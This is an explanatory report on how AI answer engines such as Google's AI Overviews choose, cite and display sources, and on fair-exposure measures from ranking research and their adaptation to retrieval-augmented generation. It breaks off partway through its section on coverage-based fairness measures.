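# Fair exposure for the sources that AI answer engines cite

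## How does an answer engine choose and show its sources?

An answer engine is a system that searches for sources, writes an answer from them and usually cites some of them. Google runs two inside its search service: AI Overviews, which are AI-written summaries shown above or among the search results, and AI Mode, where users converse with a model instead of scanning a results page. ChatGPT search, Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot Search work similarly. Google introduced an opt-in experiment in May 2023 and launched it to US users as AI Overviews a year later (Rijo 2026, *Explaining AI Overviews*). By June 2026, AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users by Google's own count (EconoTimes, *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users*). AI Mode is smaller, accounting for 6.8% of searches in October 2026 data from Similarweb, a web analytics firm (Goodwin 2026,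 *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*).

An answer engine that reads sources for the user also determines whose work the user sees. Search engines have always done some of this by ranking links. Answer engines do it at more stages, most of which the user can't see.

### From question to answer

Much of the work of choosing sources happens before anyone types a question such as "What running shoes should a beginner buy?" A crawler, a program that follows links from page to page, fetches copies of web pages, and an indexer records what each one contains in an index. According to Google's guide for website owners, a page qualifies for Google's AI features only if it is in this index, is eligible to appear in ordinary results with a snippet (a short extract), and belongs to a site with a setting that allows AI use. The setting allows it unless the owner changes it.

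The engine then decides whether to search. According to Google's developer documentation, its Gemini models first determine whether a search would improve the response, and they answer some questions without one. If a model does search, it writes one or more queries of its own, which Google calls query fan-out. In Google's example, a user asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, and the model searches for "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". The shoe question might turn into one search about cushioning and another about prices.

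Each of these searches returns its own ranked list, so the pages an answer draws on can differ considerably from the ordinary results below it. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches through Google in March and April 2026. Of the domains (roughly, websites) that the overviews cited, 29.8% did not appear on the first page of results for the same search. Fan-out probably explains part of that gap, but Google does not publish enough information to determine how much.

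Retrieval is a quick, rough pass over an enormous index. Many systems then rerank the best candidates, using a slower model to compare them more closely with the question. The engine passes only the k highest-ranked documents to the language model, a step called top-k truncation. The number k is small because each extra document takes computing time and gives the model more irrelevant text to process. The search consultancy Dejan AI, in *what extraction method is google using to build grounding snippets*, puts k at typically 5 to 20 sources for each of Google's sub-queries, but this is an outsider's reconstruction and a rough guide at best.

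Even the pages that are selected reach the model only in part. In November 2026 Google described its process in *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, which Schwartz (2026) quotes at length in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*. For an AI Overview, Google first checks that the ranked results are relevant to the search, then gives the model snippets from them as the basis for its summary, so a 3,000-word test of running shoes may be reduced to a few sentences.

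The language model then receives the retrieved documents along with the question and writes its answer from them, instead of relying only on what it learned in training. This whole design is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and Google also calls it "grounding".

According to Google, the model composes the response from the results it found, then cites and links to pages that support the information in it. An earlier Google page, *AI features and your website*, adds that its models identify more supporting pages while generating the response. So a link means that a page agrees with a sentence, but not necessarily that the sentence came from that page.

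The last step is displaying the links. Google may show a link as a small icon in the text, a card in a group of sources or an item in a carousel that the reader has to expand. Its systems choose which links to show, and how, by balancing relevance and quality signals from ordinary ranking with a clear layout and "a diverse set of helpful sources", though Google does not define "diverse" in that passage.

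### Five things a source may get

"Exposure" usually means the attention that a source can expect to receive. In a pipeline like this one, it covers at least five separate events.

Retrieval alone does little for a page, since the engine may then discard it or fail to extract any text from it. In the process that Dejan AI's *Grounding Snippets* describes, the search returns some pages, the model obtains readable text for only some of those, and the answer cites fewer still.

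Next, the page may shape the text. This is the hardest of the five to observe from outside, because influence and citation do not line up. Xu and colleagues split the overviews they had collected into 98,020 separate factual claims and checked each one against the cited pages. For 7.0% of the claims, the cited text did not address the point at all. Those words came from somewhere: an uncited page, perhaps, or the model's training. (Some may have come from cited posts and videos on social platforms, which the researchers could not reliably collect and left out of the check.)

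Third, the engine may cite the page. Fourth, the reader may notice the citation, which depends heavily on design. Google shortens long overviews by default, and the crawler that Xu and colleagues built had to press "Show more" to unfold them. A reader who does not press it does not see the rest. In October 2026, Google announced clearer links and more context about sources in *More ways to connect with the web from Search* (Budaraju, 2026). A few weeks later, Google was testing a layout that moved the source icons from the top of the overview to the bottom, as Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Placing Citation/Source Icons At Bottom Of AI Overviews*. Such a change can reduce the number of readers each cited source gets, even when the list of citations stays the same.

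Fifth, the reader may click a source link, though few do. *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* (Southern, 2026) describes an early check of ten sites in which links in Google's AI features drew clicks at under half the rate of links in web search.

Site owners can see only part of how answer engines use their pages. Since December 2026, Search Console, Google's dashboard for site owners, has reported clicks and click-through rates from AI Overviews and AI Mode, according to *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode* (Southern, 2026). It also reports impression share, which is how often AI responses on a topic included a link to the site. In its *Publisher CR Interpretative Notes*, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority defines an impression as the display of a publisher's content in an AI feature, and the click-through rate as the percentage of users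 who then click. Under that definition, a link counts as an impression even if nobody looks at it. A page that the model used but didn't cite may not appear in any of these figures.

### Who has a stake

The five events matter differently to different people, even among publishers and authors. In *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026), the CMA counts as a publisher any party that makes content available on the web, from a national newspaper to a retired coach who blogs about shoes. A site that lives on advertising needs the click. At least half of the pages cited in the overviews that Xu and colleagues collected carried display advertising, which earns nothing from a reader who stops at the summary. A public health agency might be content to shape the answer's text without receiving a visit. Someone building a reputation wants readers to notice their name.

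Readers want a correct answer with little effort, and on some questions they also want to check it or get a second opinion. To do that, they need visible citations that support the text.

The engine's owner wants readers to come back, and it sells advertising around the answer. Rijo notes that in twelve countries Google also places ads inside the overview and matches them to the overview's text as well as to the query. The owner therefore designs the page where the reader stays and has a commercial interest in it.

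The last group, the people an answer is about, is easy to forget because its members are often not sources. According to the Wikipedia article *AI Overviews*, an AI Overview stated in August 2025 that the footballer Joaquín Correa was the brother of Ángel Correa, to whom he is unrelated. Someone in that position may have no website to improve or withdraw. It matters to them which pages shaped the text and whether the model interpreted those pages correctly.

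### Compared with a page of ten links

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, put 55,936 queries to six answer engines and to traditional Google and Bing search. The answer engines showed an average of 4.3 pages from 3.4 domains, compared with 10.3 pages from 7.3 domains for the two search engines. The answer engines varied widely, and xAI's Grok cited no website in 82% of its responses.

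AI Overviews cite more sources than that average. Xu and colleagues counted a median of 8 references per overview, with a range from 1 to 32, so an overview can have nearly as many links as a classic results page. But the links in an overview serve as footnotes to text the reader has just read, while someone using a results page has to open a link to learn much.

How often users see an overview depends on what they ask, so published rates vary with the queries studied. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found overviews on 51.5% of a representative set of real users' queries in December 2025. A few months later, Xu and colleagues found them on only 13.7% of searches, but their sample consisted of trending searches, half of which were about sport and most of which were just a few keywords. Among the searches in that sample phrased as questions, the rate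 was 64.7%.

AI overviews have spread fastest in shopping searches, and someone asking about running shoes in late 2026 should expect one. In the December 2025 data, 17.4% of retail keyword searches produced an overview. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google AI Overviews now hit 88% of tracked commercial keywords, Semrush finds* that by October 2026 the marketing-data firm Semrush was finding them on 88% of the commercial keywords it tracks. The two figures come from different keyword lists, so comparing them overstates the measured increase. Within Semrush's own tracking, the rate for review keywords rose from 30% to 89% in twelve months. Rates can also change within days. *AI Overviews on branded queries tripled in September* (DemandSphere, 2026) puts the rate for brand-name searches near 27% for most of that month and at 90.5% on the 27th.

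### What the cut-off does

On a page of links, results get less attention the further down they appear. The tenth gets little, but it still gets some. Attention drops steeply after the tenth. Grossman and colleagues cite research that found more than 97% of clicks on the first page of results. A dissatisfied reader can still turn to the second page.

With top-k truncation, exposure drops off earlier than in a list of search results, and there is no second page for readers to turn to. If the model receives five documents, the sixth cannot influence the wording of the answer and will not normally be cited, so readers have nothing to notice or click. Even a tiny difference in ranking score between the fifth and sixth documents therefore gives one a full chance at exposure and the other almost none.

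A cutoff in the search results excludes the pages below it almost completely, but real engines leave some ways in. Fan-out produces several lists, each with its own cutoff, so a page that misses one may make another. Google also searches for supporting pages while it writes the answer, which can add a page that was left out earlier. Sources can also change when a query is repeated. Grossman and colleagues ran the same queries twice and found that AI Overviews changed their sources between runs more than ordinary search did. Some excluded pages will sometimes be included in these ways, but nothing ensures that they are the pages that deserve it.

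In a simple example, four pages, A, B, C and D, are equally useful for answering the question about running shoes, but the model reads only two documents (k = 2). The ranking system must still put the pages in order, so it will rank them by something other than usefulness, perhaps a closer match of wording or a better-known site. If a fixed ranking produces the order A, B, C, D, it will produce that order every time.

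If 1,000 people ask the question, the model reads A and B 1,000 times each and never reads C or D. An even split of those 2,000 readings would give each page 500. On an ordinary results page, C and D would have been listed third and fourth, still in view. Here, C's author could improve the page for a year and gain nothing until its score passes B's. C would then go from no readings to 1,000, and B would drop to zero despite being as useful as before.

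## What is fair exposure in a ranked list?

Researchers studied C's problem before answer engines existed. In 2018 two teams independently proposed that readers' attention is a scarce resource that a search engine distributes, fairly or unfairly, whenever it ranks results. Their measures assume that a person reads down a list. *Towards Fair RAG* (Kim and Diaz, 2025) adapts these measures to a language model that receives only the top few documents.

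Both teams questioned an old rule, the Probability Ranking Principle, which sorts results by how likely each one is to be relevant to the searcher. A relevance of 0.77 means 77% of the people who type the query would find the result relevant. This order serves searchers best as long as attention declines down the page, but it doesn't account for the people behind the results.

### How attention falls with rank

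Position bias is readers' habit of looking at and clicking on higher results even when lower ones are just as good. To calculate with it, researchers give each rank a weight that stands for the attention it receives. The usual formula is

weight = 1 / log₂(1 + rank)

which gives ranks 1 to 4 weights of 1, 0.63, 0.50 and 0.43. It comes from Discounted Cumulative Gain (DCG), a standard score for ranking quality that multiplies each result's relevance by the weight of its rank and adds up the products.

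Suppose the four equally useful pages about running shoes, A to D, appear on an ordinary results page. If the order never changes, A gets an exposure of 1 and D gets 0.43. If the engine rotates them so that each spends a quarter of the searches at each rank, every page gets an average exposure of (1 + 0.63 + 0.50 + 0.43) / 4 = 0.64. Readers lose nothing by the rotation, because the pages are equally useful.

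Other formulas make attention fall faster. In one, the reader continues from each result to the next with a fixed probability, called patience. With patience at 0.5, the weights are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so the first page gets eight times the exposure of the fourth instead of 2.3 times. In "cascade" models, the reader is also more likely to stop after a good result, so a page's exposure depends on both its rank and the quality of the results above it.

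### Exposure in proportion to merit

Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, start with six applicants for a software job. Three men have relevances of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and three women have 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75, so the averages differ by 0.03. Sorting by relevance puts the men in the top three places. With the logarithmic weights, the men then average 0.71 in exposure and the women 0.39. A gap of 0.03 in relevance has become a gap of 0.32 in exposure. (The paper's text puts the women's loss at 30%, but its own formula gives about 45%.)

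No fixed order fully repairs this. The most even one gives one group ranks 1, 5 and 6, and still leaves averages of 0.58 and 0.52. Singh and Joachims therefore let the engine show different orders to different searchers. If P(i, j) is the probability that item i appears at rank j, and v(j) is the weight of that rank, then

Exposure(i) = P(i, 1)·v(1) + P(i, 2)·v(2) + … + P(i, n)·v(n)

Their proportional rule then requires, for two groups G and H,

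Exposure(G) / Merit(G) = Exposure(H) / Merit(H)

where each quantity is an average over the group's members and merit means relevance. For the job-seekers this works out at 0.56 for the men and 0.54 for the women, a gap of about 0.02.

The same framework can express other fairness rules. Demographic parity gives both groups equal average exposure regardless of merit. Another rule makes expected clicks, which the paper models as exposure times relevance, proportional to merit. When applied to single items, this second rule gives every item equal exposure because relevance cancels out, and Singh and Joachims doubt that it makes sense in that case.

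Expected DCG and the fairness rules are both linear in P, so a standard linear program can find the table of probabilities that serves searchers best while satisfying a given rule. The engine then splits this table into a weighted mix of ordinary rankings, which a theorem by Birkhoff and von Neumann shows is always possible, and draws one of them for each searcher.

In a near-identical version of the job example, parity needed a mix of only two rankings and lowered DCG from 3.8193 to 3.8031, or 0.4%. The loss was small because the applicants were almost equally good. If the women's relevances had been 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, parity would have required the same mix, and roughly every second result would have been nearly useless to the employer. The proportional rule avoids this because it gives little exposure when merit is low.

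### Keeping accounts over many searches

In *Equity of Attention* (2018), Biega, Gummadi and Weikum also want attention in proportion to relevance, but for each individual item, and over a series of searches. Let A be all the attention an item has received so far and R all the relevance it has accumulated. The rule is

A₁ / R₁ = A₂ / R₂ = … = Aₙ / Rₙ

With attention and relevance on a common scale, they measure how far an engine has strayed from it as

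Unfairness = |A₁ − R₁| + |A₂ − R₂| + … + |Aₙ − Rₙ|

If we scale attention and relevance for the same four shoe pages so that each adds up to 1 per search, each page's fair share of attention is 0.25. In the first search the pages get 0.39, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.17, for an unfairness of 0.28. If the order stays fixed, total unfairness grows by 0.28 with every search and reaches about 280 after a thousand. If the pages rotate, the total returns to zero after every fourth search.

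Future queries are unknown, so Biega and colleagues have the engine choose an order one search at a time. It picks the order that makes the running total smallest, which moves up pages that have fallen behind in exposure. To protect quality, the order must keep at least a fraction θ of the DCG that sorting by relevance would give. At θ = 1 the engine can only swap ties, which is enough for the shoe pages, and at θ = 0 it can use any order.

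### Expected exposure

Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*, propose a looser standard than proportionality. For any one query, pages with the same relevance grade should have the same expected exposure. More relevant pages should still rank above less relevant ones, but a page that is twice as relevant need not get exactly twice the exposure.

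Their target is the exposure that pages would get from an ideal engine, one that knows every page's true relevance and picks at random among all the orders that put better pages first. With m relevant pages, each occupies each of the top m ranks equally often, so its target is the average weight of those ranks. If e is the exposure that a page actually gets, in expectation, and t is its target, the loss is the sum of squared differences over all pages:

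Loss = Σ(e − t)² = Σe² − 2Σet + Σt²

The term Σe² is disparity, which grows as exposure concentrates on a few pages. The term 2Σet is relevance, which grows as exposure goes to pages that should have it. The last term is constant for a given query.

For example, two pages might be useful and two useless, with the four ranks receiving 8, 4, 2 and 1 units of attention (a patience of 0.5, scaled up to avoid fractions). The target is then 6 units for each useful page and 1.5 for each useless one.

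| How the engine orders the four pages | Disparity | Relevance | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful pages on top, order fixed | 85 | 153 | 8.5 |
| Useful pages on top, order within each pair random | 76.5 | 153 | 0 |
| All four shuffled | 56.25 | 112.5 | 20.25 |
| Useless pages on top, order fixed | 85 | 72 | 89.5 |

The best and worst fixed orders have the same disparity, because disparity doesn't depend on relevance. Shuffling everything gives the lowest disparity but more than twice the loss of the best fixed order. So we can't tell whether a system treats its sources fairly from inequality alone, without considering merit.

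Diaz and colleagues also object to adding up attention across different queries, as equity of attention does. An engine could make up for neglecting a page about running shoes by promoting it in searches for sandals, where readers don't want it. The quality floor limits this, but any θ below 1 permits some of it. Balancing within each query has a different weakness. If people ask a question only three times a year, the draws have little chance to even out, so one page can still get most of the actual readers despite equal expected exposure.

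### Drawing the order at random

Under any of these rules, a single fixed ranking fails when two pages have equal merit, because one must rank higher. A fixed ranking can satisfy proportionality for individual pages only if relevance falls from rank to rank in the same proportion as attention. Group rules are easier to meet because a group's higher-ranked members can offset its lower-ranked ones. When Singh and Joachims applied parity to 25 news articles from two sources, the best solution was almost a fixed ranking.

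Stochastic ranking solves the problem of ties by drawing the order at random with set probabilities. A common method, Plackett-Luce sampling, fills the first place by a weighted draw, removes that page, draws again for the second place, and so on. Diaz and colleagues weight each page by its retrieval score raised to a power α. At α = 0, every order is equally likely. If two pages score 0.51 and 0.49, the higher-scoring one comes first in 51% of draws at α = 1, 60% at α = 10 and 98% at α = 100.

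They tested this on 440 sets of search results that research teams had submitted in 2004 to the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of benchmarks. More randomness lowered both disparity and relevance. In the runs they examined, Plackett-Luce sampling kept more relevance at every level of disparity than a method that blindly swapped pairs of results. They then trained a small neural network directly on expected exposure, using a different dataset. Its summary score for the trade-off between disparity and relevance was 0.238, which was 3.9% higher than the 0.229 from conventional training, so randomizing an ordinary ranker could already provide most of the benefit.

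Readers may be annoyed if results change order each time they search. Singh and Joachims suggest choosing the order from a code computed from the user's identity, so that each person gets the same order whenever they repeat a query, but different people get different orders.

TREC made fair exposure a shared benchmark with its Fair Ranking Track. In the 2019 task, which Biega, Diaz and colleagues (2020) describe in *Overview of the TREC 2019 Fair Ranking Track*, teams reordered abstracts of academic papers using query logs from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research. They had to represent relevant authors from several groups fairly without knowing, when they submitted, what the groups were. A year later teams had to return several rankings for every query, as an engine might for different visitors, according to *Overview of the TREC 2020 Fair Ranking Track* (2021). The organizers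 computed an author's exposure in one ranking as

Exposure(author) = Σ γ^(i − 1) · S(i)

where the sum runs over the ranks i that hold the author's papers, γ is the reader's patience, and S(i) is the probability that no earlier paper has satisfied the reader. They averaged this over all the rankings that a system returned and compared the result with the target of Diaz and colleagues.

### Pages, authors and groups

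If every page receives exposure in proportion to its merit, so does every group of pages, as Biega, Gummadi and Weikum point out. But a group can receive its fair share even when its individual members don't. In Singh and Joachims's job example, men and women can each receive a fair share as groups while exposure among the men still drops steeply from first to third. *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* (2026) adds that comparing groups is not enough to determine how much of the total unfairness lies between groups and how much lies within them. An engine could therefore give small publishers their full share as a group while giving nearly all of it to two of them.

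Rules for individual fairness depend on what counts as an individual. In *Fair ranking*, Patro, Porcaro and colleagues (2022) describe two providers with two relevant items each and a system that recommends one item at a time. Treating the items equally gives each one 25% of the exposure and each provider 50%. If one provider then uploads a disguised copy of an item, each of the five items gets 20% and that provider's share rises to 60%. Patro and colleagues suggest basing relevance partly on features that are hard to copy, such as view counts, though this would favour whoever is already popular. Dividing exposure first among providers and then among each provider's pages removes the incentive to copy, if the engine can tell who owns each page.

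### Do the measures agree?

A system might look fair by one of these definitions and unfair by another. *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Results* (Raj and Ekstrand, 2022) puts the main group measures into one notation and runs them on both book recommendations, grouped by the author's gender, and TREC submissions, grouped by the economic development of the authors' countries. The measures are similar in design. Most start from exposure weighted by position, and they differ in whether they consider relevance and in what they compare the result with.

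Even so, the measures frequently disagreed about which systems were fairer. In Raj and Ekstrand's slides for the 2022 paper, the two measures that agreed most consistently both check a protected group's share of a single list. In their earlier version, *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* (2020), one of those two agreed best with the expected exposure loss instead. Some disagreement is expected because parity and proportionality have different aims. But the results also changed with technical settings, and almost every measure was sensitive to the assumed probability that a reader stops.

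Measures that divide one group's exposure by another's also failed on real data. The ratio becomes infinite or undefined if a group has no relevant item for a query, which would happen often with a group such as local news sites. Raj and Ekstrand recommend the expected exposure measures for judging exposure against merit over many rankings. These measures avoid such ratios and can handle more than two groups and items that belong only partly to a group.

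Later work found further defects. *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (2022) lists 13 properties that such a measure might be expected to have, and the existing measures satisfied only some of them. According to *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026), several measures that compare exposure with relevance, including the one based on equity of attention, can fail to reach zero even for the fairest possible ranking. In its example, two items have relevances of 1 and 0.8, but the assumed reader looks only at the first place. The item in second place gets no attention, and alternating the two items doesn't remove the shortfall, because there is too little attention to match their combined relevance. A score of 0.3 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the lowest possible score.

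### Objections and replies

Every merit-based rule needs a merit score, which may reflect past bias. Patro and colleagues imagine four equally good workers, but prejudice in the training data gives one group scores of 0.92 and 0.91 and the other 0.90 and 0.89. When each rank gets half the attention of the one above, the first group receives 0.75 in total and the second 0.1875. Proportional exposure would nearly remove this disparity by splitting attention 50.6% to 49.4%, but it would not correct a large bias. If prejudice had halved the second group's scores, that group would get about a third of the attention, which would count as fair under the rule. Equity of attention is especially vulnerable to this problem because it uses the system's own relevance scores as merit.

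Biega and colleagues recommend giving everyone equal attention when people distrust the relevance scores and can't correct them. That works for a short list of qualified candidates but not for a web index full of irrelevant pages. Singh and Joachims point to methods that learn relevance from clicks and can correct for position bias, the advantage a page gains from being on top. These methods don't remove the searchers' own prejudice, and Singh and Joachims acknowledge that the men's small lead in their example might come from 3% of employers being biased. Whether exposure should follow merit at all is a separate moral question.

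The attention weights are also uncertain. Patro and colleagues note that layout, images and automatic summaries all change where people look, and that platforms keep changing them. An engine can estimate its own weights instead of assuming them, by varying the order of results and measuring clicks. It has to repeat the experiment after each redesign, and outsiders usually can't run it. An item that looks unlike its neighbours also draws more attention than its position predicts. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) addresses this problem by making an engine less likely to show rankings whose exposure it can't estimate.

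Even correctly measured attention may not bring the benefit that a provider wants. In another example from Patro and colleagues, two news agencies publish equally good reports of the same event, and the engine ranks one first in the first period and the other first in the second. Both get the same total exposure, but readers' interest has halved by the second period, so the agency that went first gets 0.8 units of interested attention and the other gets 0.7. Weighting attention by time would fix this case. *Beyond Exposure* (2026) instead proposes fairness in the income that providers earn, because equal exposure need not produce equal income. An engine would then need to know what a visit is worth to each site, which is harder to find out than where the site ranked.

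Group measures also require data on who belongs to which group. Platforms often lack this information for legal or privacy reasons, and Patro and colleagues warn that when platforms guess it, their errors can harm the groups the rule was meant to protect. Groups defined by popularity are also difficult to use because their members change. For example, a small publisher may grow.

When a source's group is unknown, analysts can treat "unknown" as its own group or give the source partial membership in several groups, as Raj and Ekstrand do for some of their data. Missing labels can make results misleading if a measure handles them badly. One older measure in their comparison, which checks a group's share at every tenth rank, rates any list with fewer than ten labelled items as perfectly fair. Measures of individual fairness need no group labels, but they cannot show whether the neglected pages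 come mostly from one kind of publisher.

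## How is exposure measured when a model writes the answer?

To measure exposure in a ranked list, researchers have to assume how readers' attention falls with rank and decide how much exposure each page deserves. An answer engine changes both steps because a language model reads the pages first. The person who asked the question sees only the model's text and the links beside it, so exposure in the text and exposure in the citations each need their own measures.

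### What the model reads

Kim and Diaz replace the declining weights of a results page with a machine reader that gives full attention to each of the top k documents and none to the rest:

attention(rank) = 1 if rank ≤ k, otherwise 0

A page's exposure is then the probability that it reaches the top k.

Merit changes as well, because a page can be relevant to a question without helping the model answer it. Kim and Diaz run the model on the question alone and score its output against a reference answer. Then they add a single document and score the output again. If the score rises, the document counts as useful. Dehghan and McDonald (2026) use the same test in *Who Benefits from RAG?* but also record how much the score rises.

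These labels hold only for a particular model and task. If the model already knows what a page says, the page adds nothing and counts as useless, even if the model learned the fact from that page in training. The single reference answer causes another problem, since a page that leads the model to a different but equally good running shoe may lower the score. Testing documents one at a time also misses how they combine. Ten pages with identical advice can all count as useful when the model needs only one of them, while two pages that answer the question only together may both fail. (Shapley values, which average a document's contribution over many combinations, deal with this at a higher computing cost.)

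Useful documents can easily outnumber the k places available. In one of Kim and Diaz's tasks, which used news articles, 31% of the documents counted as useful, a much larger share than is usually relevant in an ordinary search. If the number of useful documents, m, is greater than k, an ideal engine picks k of them at random, so each has a target exposure of k/m. If m is k or less, every useful document has a target of 1 and the useless ones share any places left over.

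In the running-shoe example, pages A to D are all useful and the model reads two, so each page's target is 2/4 = 0.5. A fixed ranking gives the pages exposures of 1, 1, 0 and 0, so disparity, the sum of the squared exposures, is 2. If the engine draws a random pair for each search, every page averages 0.5 and disparity falls to 1. Relevance, which is twice the sum of each page's exposure times its target, is 2 in both cases because the model reads only useful pages, so the random pairs are fairer without lowering quality.

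If the engine also included a useless fifth page and drew pairs from all five, disparity would fall further, to 0.8, but relevance would drop to 1.6.

The assumption that a model attends equally to every document in its input is doubtful. Kim and Diaz set k at 5 and used models with short inputs so that it would roughly hold, and they warn that models with long inputs attend to some documents more than others. Dehghan and McDonald make the same assumption with ten documents. If a model relies mainly on the first document in its input, an engine can give every page an equal chance of reaching the top k and still favour the page it usually puts first.

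### What the answer owes to each page

A model may read a page and use nothing from it. Kim and Diaz therefore add two measures. The attribution rate of an answer is the share of the k documents to which the answer can be attributed, and the expected attribution rate is its average over the engine's random draws:

Expected attribution rate = average of (attributed documents / k)

A page's expected attributed exposure is the probability that the model reads the page and the answer is then attributable to it. Disparity is the sum of the squares of these probabilities, as for retrieval.

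Kim and Diaz determine attribution with an entailment model, a classifier that judges whether one text supports another, rather than from links in the answer. Someone auditing a live engine could count its visible citations instead, and the arithmetic would be the same.

Suppose the model cites only A whenever A is one of its two pages, and otherwise cites both pages. A is in three of the six possible pairs, so the answer cites A half the time. It cites B only for the pairs B–C and B–D, or a third of the time, and it cites C and D as often as B. The model receives all four pages equally often, but A gets 50% more citations than any of the others.

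| | Fixed ranking | Random pairs | Random pairs, engine cites nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disparity in what the model reads | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Relevance | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Expected attribution rate | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Disparity in what the answer cites | 1 | 0.58 | 0 |

The last column shows a flaw in using disparity alone. An engine that cites no sources has zero disparity, which is a perfect score. Kim and Diaz advise monitoring the attribution rate as well, for a related reason. A low rate means the model uses only a few of the documents it receives, which can concentrate exposure even when retrieval is fair.

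A milder version of the flaw affects any engine that cites sparingly. Halving every page's citations cuts disparity to a quarter, although each page's share stays the same. With random pairs, disparity is 1 for reading and 0.58 for citation, even though citations are spread less evenly. Dividing each disparity by the square of the corresponding total exposure corrects for this and gives 0.25 for reading and 0.26 for citation.

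Kim and Diaz rescale their scores between the lowest and highest possible values for each query. They then treat the retrieval and attribution scores as directly comparable, reasoning that both sets of exposures have the same total. But attributed exposures add up to k only if the model uses everything it reads. Here the total is 2 for retrieval and 1.5 for attribution. Comparing the two stages can therefore make citation look fairer than it is.

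Dehghan and McDonald extend the measures to groups by adding the scores of each group's documents. If A and B belonged to large publishers and C and D to small ones, random pairs would give each group half the readings, but the large publishers would get 56% of the citations.

### Pages visited but not cited

Kim and Diaz know what their models read because they supplied the documents. With a commercial engine, outsiders have to rely on whatever the company discloses.

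*The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measures the attribution gap, which is the number of relevant pages in an answer's search log minus the number that the answer cites. The study covers 13,929 answers from March and April 2025, written by eleven versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar. The search logs come from LMArena, a site where users compare two models' answers to the same question.

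| Median per answer | GPT-4o | Gemini | Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages visited | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Pages cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Attribution gap | 0 | 4 | 5 |

Gemini cited nothing in 92% of its answers. Because the engines open different numbers of pages, Strauss and colleagues also used a statistical model to estimate the gap between pages opened and pages cited for a standard current-affairs question with five search results. The estimated gap was 0.18 pages for GPT-4o, 3.04 for Gemini and 3.12 for Sonar.

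The study then compared pairs of models that had answered the same question. For each extra page a model opened, it gave between 0.19 and 0.45 more citations, depending on the model. This figure varied much more among versions from the same company than between companies. It was 0.19 for one Sonar version and 0.44 for another, so how often an engine credits its sources seems to depend heavily on settings that the company can change.

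GPT-4o's small gap probably reflects incomplete logs rather than better credit to sources. OpenAI appears to leave out of its logs the pages that the model visited but didn't cite. About 7% of GPT-4o's citations pointed to pages missing from its log, and in limited tests the ordinary user interface showed far more visits than the log did.

The attribution gap can also mislead. It is zero when a model answers without searching, and 34% of Gemini's answers and 24% of GPT-4o's had no logged visits. It can also be too large, because the measure treats every logged page as relevant and read, though some may have contributed nothing. An engine could close its gap by listing every page in its log, including those that contributed nothing. Strauss and colleagues removed citations that led nowhere or didn't match the log, but they didn't check whether the remaining ones supported the text.

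The results describe models from spring 2025, accessed through the developer API, so they are a poor guide to what a user of Google or Perplexity sees in late 2026. Complete logs are still hard to get. Strauss and colleagues propose that every engine record an identifier and a relevance score for each page it retrieves, which would let outsiders compare the pages an engine retrieved with the pages it cited.

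### How much of the text a source gets

An answer can cite two sources once each but take most of its content from one and only a closing remark from the other. *GEO* (Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues, 2023) provides a way to measure this difference. The paper is about generative engine optimization, the practice of editing web pages so that answer engines feature them more. Its measure is meant to help site owners track their own visibility, but it can also show how an answer divides its space among sources.

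The simple version counts the words in the sentences that cite a source and divides by the length of the answer. If a sentence cites several sources, they split its words equally. The position-adjusted word count also gives earlier sentences more weight:

Score(source) = Σ words(s) · e^(−position(s) / number of sentences) / total words

where the sum runs over the sentences s that cite the source.

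For example, an answer might have four 20-word sentences. The first cites A, the second cites B, the third cites A and C, and the last cites nothing. By simple word count, A gets 37.5% of the answer, B gets 25% and C gets 12.5%. Adjusting for position, with the first sentence counted as position 1, lowers these shares to 25.4%, 15.2% and 5.9%. The adjusted scores no longer add up to the cited share of the text, so they are useful mainly for comparing sources.

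The position weights are mostly guesswork. Aggarwal and colleagues justify the exponential curve with studies of clicks on search results, but those studies concern lists of links and found a power law rather than an exponential curve. The formula also gives an answer's first sentence at most 2.7 times the weight of its last, however long the answer is. If most readers stop after two sentences, or never press "Show more", the formula overstates the exposure of sources near the end.

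Citation style affects the scores too. If an engine puts one link at the end of each paragraph, the source gets credit for only the last sentence, even if the whole paragraph came from it. A sentence that cites a source may also contain little of that source's material.

Besides the counts, Aggarwal and colleagues use a "subjective impression" score, for which a language model rates qualities such as a citation's influence, its uniqueness and how likely a reader is to click it. But the word count has remained the standard. *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), for example, still uses the position-adjusted version as its main measure.

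### How evenly an answer covers its sources

Word counts depend on where the engine puts its citations. Coverage measures ignore that placement and compare the answer's content with each cited page. Li, Zhang and colleagues developed these measures in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (2024) to check whether summaries fairly represent groups of documents, such as positive and negative product reviews. In *Answer Bubbles* (2026), Huang, Goyal and colleagues adapted them to the individual sources that answer engines cite.

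Huang and colleagues have a language model split the answer into single factual claims. They download the cited pages and cut the text into overlapping chunks of about 100 words. An entailment model then estimates the probability that each chunk supports each claim. A page's score for a claim is the highest probability among its chunks, and the page's coverage, p, is the average of those scores over the claims.

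Equal Coverage measures how far the K cited pages lie from their average coverage, p̄:

Equal Coverage = (|p₁ − p̄| + |p₂ − p̄| + … + |p_K − p̄|) / K

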